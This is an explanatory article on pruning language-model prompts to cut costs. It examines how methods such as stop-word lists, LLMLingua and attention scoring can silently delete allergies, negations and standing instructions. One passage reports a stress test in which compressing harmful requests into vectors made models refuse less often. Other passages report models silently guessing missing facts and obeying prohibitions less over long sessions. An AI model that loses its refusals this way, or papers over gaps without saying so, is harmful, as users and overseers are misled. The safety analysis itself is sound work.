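# Loss of safety-relevant content when language-model prompts are pruned to cut costs

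## What input pruning is and what it can remove

Input pruning is the deletion of part of a prompt before it reaches a language model, to save money or time. The prompt is everything the model receives, including the user's question, instructions from the company that runs the service, attached documents, and earlier turns of the conversation. The program or model that shortens the prompt is called the compressor. Companies and hospitals that send long records to a model have reason to use one, and the makers of compressors maintain that the essential content survives. The safety question is whether that content includes details such as an allergy on page 40 of a patient's record, or a user's instruction, given an hour earlier, to delete nothing without asking.

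### Why people shorten prompts

Language models read text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and providers charge for each one. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A single question costs almost nothing, but a long session costs far more than its length suggests because programs commonly resend the whole history at every turn, as OpenAI's published sample code for developers does. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the conversation is 100,000 tokens long after 50 turns. Sending it once would cost 80 cents, but by then the program has sent 2.55 million tokens, for about $20.

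Discounts for repeated text can also cut this bill. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for text it has kept from an earlier request, a fortieth of the normal price. With that discount, the same 50 turns would cost about $1.30, excluding any fee for storing the text. A compressor that changes the early part of a prompt can lose the discount, because the prompt no longer matches the stored text. The financial case for pruning is therefore strongest when the text is new to the provider, such as a patient's record on its first reading.

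Longer prompts also slow the response. A model has to process its whole input before it can begin to answer, and its architecture relates every token to every other, so n tokens form n² pairs (Anthropic, *Effective context engineering for AI agents*). But running the compressor also takes time. In *Prompt Compression in the Wild*, Kummer, Jurkschat and colleagues (2026) measured savings of up to 18% of total response time in favourable conditions, and either no saving or a net delay in others.

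Answer quality is another reason to prune. Engineers use the term "context rot" for the way models recall an input's contents less accurately as it grows. Researchers disagree about the cause. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put irrelevant text between a problem and its question, and found that models of the time made more mistakes even when they could recite the problem word for word. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, found that neutral filler barely reduced the accuracy of most of the small models tested on a lookup task, whereas statements that contradicted the right answer eliminated most of it. The two studies used different tasks, and Liu allows that length may still hurt reasoning.

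This disagreement affects which text is worth removing. If length itself causes the harm, deleting nearly any low-value word should help. If contradiction causes it, deleting "the" and "of" achieves little, and removing outdated or conflicting statements is more useful. The full prompt isn't a perfectly safe baseline in either case. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), some models obeyed certain prohibitions less and less over 25 turns.

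### The families of methods

Pruning methods differ in the size of the pieces they remove and in whether they use the user's question to choose what to delete. Methods that use the question are called query-aware, and the rest are called query-agnostic. The retention ratio is the share of the original tokens that a method keeps, so at a ratio of 0.2 it removes four fifths of them. Many papers report the inverse, which in this case is "5× compression".

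The simplest method uses a script to remove every word on a fixed list, which a programmer fills with words that carry little content of their own, such as articles and prepositions. This needs no model and costs almost nothing to run, but the result depends on which words are listed. The stop-word lists that programmers inherited from search engines often include "no" and "not". Removing those words does little harm when the task is to match documents to keywords, but it can reverse the meaning of a prescription.

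Scoring methods make a new ranking of tokens for each text. The best-known ones, Selective Context and LLMLingua, use a language model to estimate how predictable each token is and delete the most predictable. A successor, LLMLingua-2, uses a classifier trained to mark tokens for keeping or deletion. *Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), gives an example in which the statement that Earth "is considered the only known planet suitable for life" is pruned to "only known planet suitable life". The pruned version keeps the main point but loses the hedge "is considered". The survey reports that LLMLingua achieves compression of up to 20×, a retention ratio of 0.05.

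Other methods keep or drop whole sentences, sections or documents, often by ranking them on their relevance to the question. Whatever remains stays grammatical, and a "not" cannot come loose from its verb. The danger is of a different sort: a warning that has no obvious connection with the question can disappear as a block. Some commercial services delete at this scale by rule. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a setting that clears old tool results, such as files or web pages that an agent fetched earlier, before the prompt reaches the model. (An agent is a language model that acts through software tools.)

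Hospital notes, email threads and agent logs contain repeated text, which can be pruned by removing duplicates. A program compares passages and keeps one copy of each. This should lose very little when the copies are exact. Near-copies are harder, because two progress notes may be identical except for a dose, and if the program keeps only one note, the dose it keeps may not be the current one. Liu recommends both removing duplicates and resolving conflicts before simply shortening the text, but these are separate tasks, and a program built to remove duplicates can resolve conflicts wrongly.

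Compaction replaces the earlier history of a chatbot or agent with a shorter version, usually a summary, when the history grows too long. Anthropic's *Compaction*, a page of developer documentation, describes how the model writes a summary once the input passes a threshold, by default 150,000 tokens, and the system then drops the older messages and continues from the summary alone. The default instruction is to include anything helpful to further progress on the task, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." It does not mention prohibitions set by the user, though developers can substitute an instruction that does. UK AISI's *Compaction*, the manual page of a testing tool from Britain's AI Security Institute, also uses the term for editing the history.

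Soft compression turns text into a few learned vectors, lists of numbers that the model takes in as if they were tokens. The In-Context Autoencoder (ICAE), for example, converts up to 512 tokens into as few as 32 vectors. People cannot read these vectors, and the method requires access to the model's internals, which ordinary commercial interfaces do not give. In *Fix the Structural Bottleneck*, Ye, Yan and colleagues (2026) judge that existing soft-compression methods still perform well below using the full text.

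Evidence about compaction and soft compression applies only partly to pruning, because neither method deletes single tokens. In compaction, a summariser writes new sentences, and whether it passes on a rule depends on its instructions and on what it treats as important. Its failure rate does not carry over to a program that ranks tokens by predictability. Some findings about compaction may still apply. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) starts from the premise that an agent compacts before the next question arrives, so the summary cannot depend on that question, and each later round can only discard more. A query-agnostic pruner also selects tokens without using the question. What a model does after a rule is lost may also not depend much on how it was lost. Evidence from soft compression is less relevant, since that method leaves no deleted words to identify. Its main use here is to show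 that preserving a text's meaning may not be enough.

### Facts, instructions and a third kind of harm

A critical fact is a detail whose loss could lead to a worse decision, such as an allergy, a dose, a negation, or a date. For example, someone planning a dinner might paste a long group chat into a chatbot and ask for a menu. In the chat, between two jokes, one guest says she cannot eat shellfish. If the compressor drops that line, the chatbot may suggest prawns.

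A standing instruction applies for the rest of a session unless the user revises or revokes it or its scope ends sooner. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, call it a "side constraint" and define it as an instruction whose removal leaves the main task intact but changes the range of acceptable behaviour. In their example, a user asks an assistant to let Sarah know that the user will be late, and to show a draft before sending anything from then on. If the second half is removed, the assistant still emails Sarah, but it sends that email and any later ones without showing the user a draft. Not all standing instructions concern safety, as Wang and colleagues also count preferences about the form of an answer.

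An examiner can check for a lost fact by asking the model about it, but has to watch what the model does to catch a lost instruction. A lost fact is also often easier to recover, because an agent can reopen the file or database it came from, while an instruction typed into a chat may not exist anywhere else.

In a third kind of harm, the text keeps its meaning but the model no longer behaves safely. A model trained to refuse harmful requests will often decline one such as "Tell me how to commit fraud". In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) converted whole requests like this into vectors and found that models refused less often, although the vectors still carried the content of the request. Their explanation is that refusal depends on a particular pattern of activity inside the model, which an encoder trained only to reproduce text is not trained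 to preserve. They designed the experiment as a stress test. Soft compression is normally applied to a long document and leaves the user's question as plain text, so the result shows that the technique can weaken refusal but does not indicate how often this happens in use.

### Silent loss

Silent loss occurs when pruning deletes a critical fact or standing instruction without notifying the model or the user. Most token pruning leaves no sign that text was removed, but some agent software replaces an old tool result with a short placeholder, so the model can see the gap and fetch the material again.

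Silent loss is hard to notice partly because the shortened prompt still reads as complete. Summaries are designed to be fluent. Pruned text is choppy throughout, so one more missing word doesn't stand out. In an invented example, pruning cuts "Do not give the patient aspirin with the warfarin" to "give patient aspirin warfarin". The cut removes "not" along with the other small words, and nothing in the result shows that the instruction has been reversed. A missing line is even harder to notice. If pruning removes a guest's message about a shellfish allergy from a chat about a dinner, the chat still looks normal, because most guests have no allergy to report.

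Models tend to answer even when the prompt lacks information they need. In *When Confidence Fails* (2026), a test on medical questions, models seldom chose "insufficient information" even after the correct answer had been removed. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which models assumed values for omitted facts, without comment, in 41.1% of cases. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 leading models as agents and found that they had more trouble detecting missing information than a missing tool. These tests used incomplete tasks, not pruned prompts. They may well understate how hard it is to detect what pruning has removed, because their designers built each task around a gap that a careful reader could find.

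In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models an original text and a copy with some lines removed. Models from that year often failed to name the missing lines. They suggest this is because attention works on tokens that are present, and a gap contains none. Models did much better when the gaps were explicitly marked. Newer models may be better at the comparison, but a model that receives a pruned prompt has no original to compare it with.

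Users are rarely in a better position to notice the loss, because they know what they typed but most services do not display what the model received. The compacted history that OpenAI's service returns is encrypted, and the documentation describes it as not meant for people to interpret. Wang and colleagues observe that smooth progress on the task also makes it seem that nothing is wrong. For example, an assistant that has lost the rule about drafts still writes good emails.

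### The dispute

One argument for pruning is that language is redundant. People can understand telegrams and headlines, and so can language models. *Prompt Compression in Production Task Orchestration* (2026) traces the idea to Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory, which shows that a message can be shortened without loss only to a limit set by its information content. According to Kummer and colleagues, LLMLingua also assumes that predictable tokens carry little essential information, though they class such methods as lossy. The second argument is that extra text distracts the model. Anthropic advises developers to look for the smallest set of informative tokens that will produce the desired result. On this view, a well-pruned prompt can be safer than a bloated one because a warning has less text to compete with.

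Critics accept that much of the text is dispensable, but they object to the evidence, which consists largely of average scores on standard benchmarks. Suppose that one prompt in 200 contains a fact that decides the answer, and that a compressor deletes every one of these facts. Accuracy falls by half a percentage point. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions with a score near 80%, chance alone moves the result by more than that, so the compressor could appear harmless. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, argue that the design of agent tests also hides such losses. The goal in these tests is fixed and the agent's work is saved on disk, where the agent can reread whatever the summary left out, so scores hold up even when the rules of the task are lost. *Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments* (2026) proposes never shortening safety policies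 unless a validated formal version replaces them.

Anthropic recommends compaction but also warns that overly aggressive use can lose "subtle but critical context whose importance only becomes apparent later". Both positions could be right about the same compressor, since it could leave the average score unharmed and still cause rare but serious failures. To find out, someone has to place known facts and instructions in a text, prune it, and check what happened to each one.

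## How pruning methods choose what to delete, and what theory predicts

A compressor must rank the words of a prompt before deleting any, and the ranking rule alone is enough to make some predictions about which critical facts will be lost. Common rules rank words by grammatical type, predictability, the output of a trained classifier, or attention weights inside a language model. None of these rules measures how deleting a word would affect the user.

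### Word lists and parts of speech

*Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (Chokshi, 2026) combines eleven fixed rules for shortening text in a pipeline whose stages a user can switch on and off. One stage deletes stopwords, using the English list from NLTK, a free Python library for processing text. Like many such lists, it includes "no" and "not". Chokshi first removes negations and question words such as "why" from the list, because deleting them from a prompt would change its meaning "catastrophically".

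Other words on NLTK's list can still be removed despite the exemption, including "if", "before", "after", "until", "above", "below" and "only". The exemption also works only if it includes contracted forms, because the pipeline can turn "do not" into "don't" before it removes stopwords, and "don't" is on the list too.

Another stage removes articles and auxiliary verbs, including "could" and "should". It would cut "The mass could be malignant" to "mass malignant", which turns a possibility into a finding. A stage that reduces words to their dictionary form would turn "patient stopped warfarin" into "patient stop warfarin", which makes a record of a past event look like an order.

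The most aggressive stage is what Chokshi informally calls "caveman" mode. A program tags each word with its part of speech and keeps only nouns, verbs, adjectives, numerals, question words and negations. As an illustration, take the note "stop warfarin before surgery; do not restart until reviewed". (Warfarin prevents blood clots and makes bleeding during an operation more dangerous.) Working through it word by word:

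- "stop", "do", "restart" and "reviewed" are verbs and stay.
- "warfarin" and "surgery" are nouns and stay.
- "not" is a negation and stays.
- "before" and "until" are on no keep-list and go.

The result is "stop warfarin surgery do not restart reviewed", without "before" and "until". A capable model can probably infer "before", since patients normally stop the drug before surgery. "Until" is harder to infer. Without it, the instruction could mean that the patient should never restart warfarin, or that the review has already taken place. The first reading would leave the patient without protection against clots, and the second would restart the drug too early, even though the pruned text keeps "not". The keep-list also omits adverbs, so "twice" and "immediately" could be deleted too.

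Fixed rules have one safety advantage over the methods that follow. The same text always gives the same output, and each deletion traces back to an entry on a list or a part-of-speech tag. A pharmacist could read the list and object to it before anyone used it. But the savings are modest. Stopword removal shortened Chokshi's test prompts by about 30%, and caveman mode shortened them by about 35%.

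### Predictability scores

Selective Context replaces the fixed list with a score that depends on the surrounding text. Li, Dong and colleagues (2023), who introduced it in *Compressing Context to Enhance Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models*, use a quantity from information theory, self-information:

I(t) = −log₂ P(t | preceding text)

Here P is the probability that a small language model assigns to the token t, given the text before it. A token with a probability of 1 in 2 scores 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 scores 10 bits. The method adds up the token scores in each noun phrase, ranks the phrases together with the remaining single words, and deletes everything below a chosen percentile. It scores each sentence separately because Li and colleagues noticed that models otherwise tend to give lower scores to later text.

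The probabilities in the table below are invented for illustration. A clinical record has the heading "Allergies:" followed by "no known drug allergies". The last row shows a different patient's record, in which the name of an antibiotic follows the heading.

| Token | Invented probability | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| no | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| known | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| drug | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| allergies | 0.95 | 0.07 |
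| rifampicin (other record) | 0.0005 | 11.0 |

"No" scores low because it usually follows that heading. Suppose the compressor works on single tokens and deletes every token under half a bit. If the heading stays, the record reads "Allergies: known drug", the opposite of what the clinician wrote. With a cut at 2 bits, nothing remains after the heading, and a reader cannot tell whether the patient has no known allergies or was never asked. Rifampicin survives both cuts, as intended.

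Scoring by phrase would prevent this reversal, since the four words form one noun phrase and are kept or deleted together. But Li and colleagues do not merge verb phrases, so a "not" in front of a verb is scored separately. A phrase's score is also a sum, so long phrases tend to outrank single short words. The method does protect a surprising negation. For example, if "not" has a probability of 0.1 after "the patient must", it scores 3.3 bits. The negations most at risk are the routine ones in templates and checklists.

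The percentile causes a different problem because it is relative to each text. When it is set at 50, the compressor removes half the phrases from any text, whether that is a rambling email or a dense list of doses.

*LLMLingua* (Jiang, Wu et al., 2023) ranks tokens by perplexity, which for a single token is 1/P and therefore gives the same order as self-information. Its main additions concern how much to delete from each part of the prompt. A "budget controller" keeps 85% of the instructions and 90% of the question, then allots the remaining token budget to the rest of the prompt. For example, a retention ratio of 0.2 allows 400 tokens for a 2,000-token prompt with 100 tokens of instructions, 50 of question and 1,850 of other material. The instructions use 85 and the question 45, which leaves 270 for the other material, or about 15% of it.

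The method of Jiang and colleagues prunes worked examples more heavily than instructions, and a patient's record or an old chat would be treated like the worked examples. A prohibition is therefore much more likely to survive in the instructions than in a message from an hour ago, regardless of its importance. Even the instructions lose about one token in seven.

Pruning the remaining material then takes two steps. The controller ranks whole examples by perplexity and keeps the least predictable ones, up to twice the allowance. Next, the compressor splits the text into 100-token segments and deletes the most predictable tokens in each. It scores each segment using the shortened versions of earlier segments as the preceding text. This fixes a flaw in simpler scoring, which can treat a word as predictable because of earlier words that pruning has removed. The flaw remains within each segment,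 where scores still depend on the full wording.

Every segment from the same part of the prompt gets the same ratio. In the example above, a 100-token segment containing ten doses would keep about 15 tokens, and so would a 100-token segment of small talk.

Token-level pruning can also break words apart. A rare word usually takes several tokens, and the later ones may be deleted because they are easy to predict from the first. Jiang and colleagues print compressed prompts that contain "highl pens" for highlighter pens and "reanged" for rearranged. A reader can work out these words. If only "hydr" remained of a drug name, it would be harder to tell whether the drug was hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, or hydroxyzine, an antihistamine.

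*LongLLMLingua* (2023), a follow-up paper, says that predictable tokens are assumed to be dispensable because they contribute little to the model's overall entropy gain. That is not enough to justify the assumption, because entropy gain measures how far a word narrows down what the text might have been and doesn't account for what someone will do with the text.

*The Perplexity Paradox* (Johnson, 2026) offers some evidence that predictable tokens can be important. In an analysis of 723 tokens, the numbers in maths problems had lower perplexity than the words around them because they sat in predictable grammatical slots, and the compressor deleted them although the answers depended on them. It kept the symbols of programming languages, which had high perplexity. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the sample is small and comes from a single author. Clinical notes also contain many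 numbers in predictable slots, such as the figure between a drug's name and "mg".

### A classifier trained on deletions

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *LLMLingua-2*, accept part of this criticism. They argue that entropy is not aligned with the goal of compressing prompts, and that a model reading left to right misses what later words reveal about a token. They instead use a classifier that reads the text on both sides of each word and outputs the probability that the word should stay.

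Pan and colleagues obtained the training data by asking GPT-4 to shorten transcripts of council meetings, in pieces of at most 512 tokens. They told it to delete unimportant words, and not to reorder, change or add any. A matching program then labelled each original word as kept or dropped. They discarded the 5% of examples in which GPT-4 had introduced the most new words, and the 10% with the worst matches. In use, the compressor multiplies the number of words by the retention ratio and keeps that many of the highest-scoring words, in their original order. It scores each word by averaging the scores of its tokens, and keeps or drops the whole word, so it does not produce fragments such as "highl".

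The score estimates whether GPT-4 would have kept the word, so it depends on GPT-4's choices about what to keep. Pan and colleagues found that GPT-4 favoured nouns, adjectives and numerals, so drug names and doses will probably survive pruning more often than "not" and "until". GPT-4 also dropped some sentences entirely. In one example, a city manager recommends three resolutions and describes each, but GPT-4's version mentions "three resolutions" and describes only two.

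Training also treats all mistakes alike, because it minimises the average error over all words. Wrongly dropping "not" from a prohibition counts no more than wrongly dropping "um" from a remark. Council meetings contain many filler words and probably few safety-critical prohibitions. Pan and colleagues suggest that patterns of redundancy may be similar across subjects, which is plausible for filler words, but it is less clear that patterns of importance are similar too.

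GPT-4 kept about 39% of the tokens on average. Setting the ratio of tokens kept to 0.2 therefore makes the compressor delete roughly half of what GPT-4 would have kept, and the training labels contain no information about which half matters more. The classifier still ranks the words, but only by the probability that GPT-4 would have kept each one. By default, the compressor applies the same ratio to every text, though Pan and colleagues also describe a variant that applies one probability threshold across a collection, so that dense texts keep more.

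### Attention scores

A language model computes attention weights as it processes text. For each pair of tokens i and j, the weight A[i, j] determines how much of token j's content flows into the model's representation of token i. A model has many layers, and each layer has several "heads" that compute separate sets of weights. Piya and Beheshti (2025), in *ConTextual*, use these weights to shorten clinical notes before a model summarises them. They average the weights over the heads of each layer l to get Ā_l, and define the importance of token i in a text of n tokens as:

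I_i = Σ_l w_l · (1/n) · Σ_j Ā_l[i, j], where w_l = α + (1 − α) · l/L

L is the number of layers. Piya and Beheshti set α to 0.5, so the weight w_l rises from just over one half in the first layer to 1 in the last. The compressor keeps the highest-scoring tokens up to the budget.

The formula as printed has a problem if A follows the usual convention, in which the weights in each row add up to 1. The inner sum then runs over a complete row and equals 1 for every token. Here is an invented set of weights for a text of three tokens, in a model where each token can draw only on itself and earlier ones:

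| | from token 1 | from token 2 | from token 3 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| into token 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| into token 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 |
| into token 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Column sum | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | |

The row sums are identical, so the formula gives every token the same importance. The published code may well sum the columns instead, which measure how much each token contributes to the others. This would rank the tokens but favour the start of the text, because token 1 can contribute to three positions and token 3 only to itself. In a hospital note, the latest medication change is often near the end.

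Even without that skew, attention weights describe how information moves through a model while it processes the note. A token may receive little attention because nothing else in the note refers to it, as with an allergy entered once in a header. In Piya and Beheshti's published demonstration of their method, the method deletes an ibuprofen allergy.

### The best possible trade-off

All these methods could be bad approximations to something better, so it is worth asking what a perfect compressor would do. Nagle, Girish and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression*, answer this with rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with compression that loses something. They define two quantities:

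- The rate is the average of the shortened prompt's length divided by the original length. It corresponds to the retention ratio.
- The distortion is the average error of the model's answers when it receives the shortened prompt. In the simplest version an answer counts 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong.

The distortion-rate function D*(R) is the smallest distortion that any compressor can achieve at a rate of at most R. Finding it means choosing the probability of replacing each possible prompt with each possible shorter one. Average distortion and average rate are both linear in these probabilities, so the task is a linear program, a well-understood type of problem. In one form of the solution, each token kept adds a fixed penalty, and the best compressor picks the version of each prompt with the lowest sum of expected error and total penalty.

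The best possible compressor therefore keeps a piece of text only if it prevents enough error for its length, averaged over all the questions users might ask. In an invented medical record of 100 lines, each ten tokens long, every question depends on exactly one line, and the model fails if that line is missing. Twenty lines about the current illness each decide 4.9% of the questions, or 98% together. The other 80 lines share the remaining 2%, and one of them, the allergy line, decides 0.2%. At a retention ratio of 0.2, the best possible compressor keeps only the 20 lines about the illness, so it fails on every question about the allergy even though its average error is 2%.

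Better engineering would not change this result, because the compressor is already optimal for the goal it was given, so the goal has to change. The framework allows any measure of error, so a hospital could count a mistake about an allergy as heavily as 100 ordinary mistakes. The allergy line would then be worth 20 points against 4.9 for each of the others, and the compressor would keep it in place of one of them. Ordinary mistakes would rise from under 2% to 6.7% of all questions. Protecting rare facts takes space from common ones, so developers who want their method's average to look as good as possible have a reason not to do it.

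More generally, if the average error is D and a share p of the questions depends on critical facts, the error on those questions can be as high as D/p, capped at 100%. With D at 2% and p at 0.2%, the error on those questions could be 100%. The average limits their error only when D is smaller than p. LLMLingua-2's training goal is an average of this kind, as is ConTextual's stated objective of maximising the total similarity between notes and their shortened versions.

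A query-aware compressor avoids much of the dilemma because it has the question in advance. It can keep only the one relevant line, at a retention ratio of 0.01, and make no errors. Nagle and colleagues illustrate this with the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* and the question "How were the times?" A query-aware compressor can reduce the passage to "best worst," while a query-agnostic one has to preserve wisdom, foolishness, light and darkness in case someone asks about them.

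They also computed the limits for an artificial dataset of binary strings and compared existing methods with them. Most methods fell far short of the best achievable performance. Only their own method, which is query-aware and adjusts how much it compresses each prompt, beat the theoretical optimum for query-agnostic compressors. The gap between the query-aware and query-agnostic limits may differ for ordinary language, but the query-aware limit can't be worse, because a query-aware compressor can always ignore the question.

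The advantage of query-aware compression depends on how the compressor decides what is relevant. The theoretical optimum takes the correct answer into account, so for the question "What can she take for a headache?" it would keep the ibuprofen allergy. A practical compressor that looks for text resembling the question may not, because the question does not mention allergies. Standing instructions are even harder to recognize as relevant, because a rule such as "show me a draft before you send anything" bears on nearly every later request but resembles few of them. A query-aware system may also have to compress the same document again for each new question, as Pan and colleagues point out.

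### How small losses add up

A real record holds many facts, and a decision may depend on any of them. If a record contains 20 critical facts, and each independently has a 99% chance of surviving pruning, the chance that all of them survive is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. About 18% of such records would therefore be missing at least one critical fact.

| Chance that each fact survives | Records that lose at least one of 20 facts |
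|---|---|
| 0.95 | 64% |
| 0.99 | 18% |
| 0.999 | 2% |
| 0.9995 | 1% |

A developer could truthfully report that 99% of critical facts survive, and a hospital could find that nearly one record in five is incomplete.

The assumption of independence matters less than it might seem. If every record lost either all 20 facts or none, only 1% of records would be affected. If no record ever lost more than one fact, the share would be 20%. Every other pattern falls in between. Real losses probably cluster, because a rule that deletes one stock phrase will tend to delete similar ones. They may also repeat across records. If a hospital's template puts the same words before every allergy, a compressor that mishandles those words can do so for every patient.

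Repeated pruning has a similar effect on a single fact. A fact with a 99% chance of surviving each round has an 18% chance of being gone after 20 rounds. A compressor with a fixed ratio makes this worse because it must delete the same share of an already shortened text each time. Three rounds at a ratio of 0.5 leave an eighth of the original.

### When a model can restore what is missing

Defenders of pruning can reasonably answer much of this by arguing that the model reading the shortened prompt can infer the predictable words that were deleted. If "no" has a probability of 0.8 after "Allergies:", deleting it should do little harm.

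Under certain conditions, a reader can provably recover everything a compressor deletes. Suppose the compressor deletes only tokens with a probability above one half and marks each gap, and the reader has the same predictive model and works from left to right. Only one token at each gap can have a probability above one half, so the reader always fills it in correctly. The damaged line "Allergies: known drug", with its two gaps marked, would be restored to "Allergies: no known drug allergies".

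Actual pruning departs from these conditions. The cut-off is set by a length budget, and removing four fifths of the tokens will usually mean deleting many with a probability of one half or less. The output does not normally mark the gaps. The model that reads the pruned prompt also differs from the one that scores the tokens. Kummer and colleagues list the scorer as a 7-billion-parameter model for LLMLingua and a 124-million-parameter model for its small version, both small by current standards. Jiang and colleagues try to reduce this mismatch by training the small model on text from the large one. But, as Nagle and colleagues observe, the designer of a prompt compressor controls only the compressor, not the model that reads its output. Classical information theory usually lets the designer build the sender and the receiver together.

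Restoration experiments show that models can recover much of what pruning deletes. Li and colleagues used Selective Context to remove the research background from a prompt containing a paper on self-driving cars. When asked about the background, a model still inferred the field correctly. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 reconstruct a worked maths problem from about a seventeenth of its tokens, and it recovered all nine steps. GPT-3.5 struggled with such reconstructions, which suggests that more capable models are better at them and that today's models would do better still.

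Other examples from the same papers show a limit that better models cannot remove. One prompt asked how many fruits were in a list that included a nectarine, a strawberry and a banana. After LLMLingua cut the prompt to a seventh of its length, GPT-4's reconstruction was fluent and had six fruits and the right total, but it replaced those three with an apple, a pear and a peach. In the LLMLingua-2 paper, a speaker says that an energy programme operates in 28 counties. In the reconstruction, "20 out of 28 counties" have completed projects. Pan and colleagues use this example to support their claim that no essential information is lost.

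In each case the model restored what is typical of such texts and guessed at the details specific to the one that had been pruned. Li and colleagues make the same distinction, without drawing the conclusion, when they justify deletion partly on the ground that a model has already learned much of the content in training. That is true of how warfarin works but not of Mrs Smith's dose. Johnson's experiments with programming tasks also support the distinction, since a model can work out how to write a function but not what someone else decided to call it. When Johnson put the function's signature (its name and inputs) back into heavily pruned tasks, the pass rate rose from 5.3% to 39.3%, and errors caused by undefined names fell from 86.1% to 6.1%.

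The reply is weakest for numbers, because a wrong guess looks much like a right one. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a user asks a model to reformat a table of beam energies from a radiotherapy machine. With the full prompt, the model returned 32 energies and 32 weights. With LLMLingua's version, which was about half the length, it returned 12 energies and 24 weights and gave no warning. The first weight had changed from 0.0000173 to 1,730,000, partly because a minus sign was missing. Selective Context damaged the same prompt more obviously, and the model replied that it could not see a table and asked for it, which was safer. A current model might well notice that the two columns no longer match, but it would still need the original to correct them.

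The other common reply is that a developer can exempt negations from deletion, as Chokshi does. This adds little to the length of most prompts, and it would have prevented the reversal in the allergy example. However, it does not protect the words that the negation applies to. If a compressor must keep "not" but can delete the words around it, "Do not give ibuprofen; paracetamol is fine" can become "not paracetamol fine". Many prohibitions also contain no negation, so the developer would have to exempt "avoid", "hold" and "nil by mouth" separately, as well as the "until" in the warfarin note.

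## General tests of the claim that essential content survives

Most published tests of pruning compare a model's answers to benchmark questions with the full prompt and with the pruned one. They show fairly well how pruning affects performance on ordinary tasks, but are less informative about whether critical facts survive, because few of them check what the compressor deleted.

### What the makers claim

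The best-known claims date from 2023 and 2024, when language models were much weaker. *CompactPrompt* (Choi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) summarises two of them: Selective Context lets a model process twice as much content with 36% less memory and 32% less time, and LLMLingua compresses prompts by up to 20× "with minimal performance loss", as measured by benchmark scores.

Pan and colleagues claim more for LLMLingua-2. They describe compressing prompts "without losing crucial information" and say their design guarantees "the faithfulness of the compressed prompt to the original". That guarantee means only that the compressed prompt contains no added words, since LLMLingua-2 works by deleting them. A prescription that has lost the word "not" would still count as faithful in this sense.

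The main test of LLMLingua-2 used questions about council meetings, with GPT-3.5 answering. LLMLingua-2 cut the transcripts from about 3,000 tokens to 970, and exact answers fell only from 87.8% to 86.9%. That is a good result for a cut of two thirds, although the compressor had trained on other meetings from the same collection. Two older methods, Selective Context and LLMLingua, kept slightly more text but scored 66.3% and 67.5%, a loss of about 20 points. *PIS* (2025), which introduces another rival method, likewise describes LLMLingua's version of a meeting transcript as suffering from "critical information loss". Both criticisms come from developers of competing methods, who have an interest in making the older ones look bad, but a 20-point loss is hard to dismiss.

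### What the scores measure

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Exact match, its strictest form, requires the same words as the reference answer, usually ignoring capitalization. Losing a fact lowers accuracy only if a question depends on that fact and the model can't answer from memory or by guessing.

Summaries and other long answers have no single correct wording, so researchers compare them with a reference text. ROUGE measures how many words the two texts share. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed:

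precision = LCS / length of the candidate

recall = LCS / length of the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table compares two sentences with an example reference, "The patient should not take ibuprofen with warfarin". One drops "not", and the other gives the same warning in other words.

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient should take ibuprofen with warfarin | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
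| Ibuprofen is unsafe for anyone on warfarin | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |

All seven words of the first candidate occur in the reference in the same order, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 7/8. The dangerous sentence scores more than three times as high as the safe one.

BERTScore was designed to handle paraphrase. A language model turns each token into a vector that reflects its meaning in context. The measure matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other, then averages the similarities. Doing this in both directions gives precision and recall, which combine into an F1 score as before. This treats the paraphrase more fairly but barely penalizes the missing "not". Suppose the seven shared words each match at 0.98, and the closest match for "not" is 0.60. Precision is then 0.98, recall is 0.93, and the score is 0.96. On the scale Chokshi uses, a score above 0.95 means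 that two texts are essentially equivalent.

Neither measure gives extra weight to words that safety depends on. In the example, "not" is one of eight words. In a 200-word answer, omitting it would still leave a ROUGE-L score above 0.99.

BERTScores also fall in a narrow range, which makes them easy to misread. *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) included a control that kept about half of the words, chosen at random. When models had to reconstruct or summarise the original from these words, their outputs still had BERTScores between 0.81 and 0.93. The 0.93 came from reconstructing school maths problems. When models had to solve such problems from a random half of the words, they got 3% right, compared with 34% with the full text.

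The council-meeting test shows the same thing. LLMLingua lowered the score on questions by 20 points, but the BERTScore of the summaries fell only from 89.0 to 86.4 on a scale of 100. Summaries written from transcripts compressed with LLMLingua-2 scored slightly higher on ROUGE-1 than those written from the full transcripts.

Most studies apply these measures to the model's output rather than to the pruned prompt. If pruning removes the mention of an allergy, the score is therefore affected only when the answer would have mentioned it.

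### Where pruning does little harm, or helps

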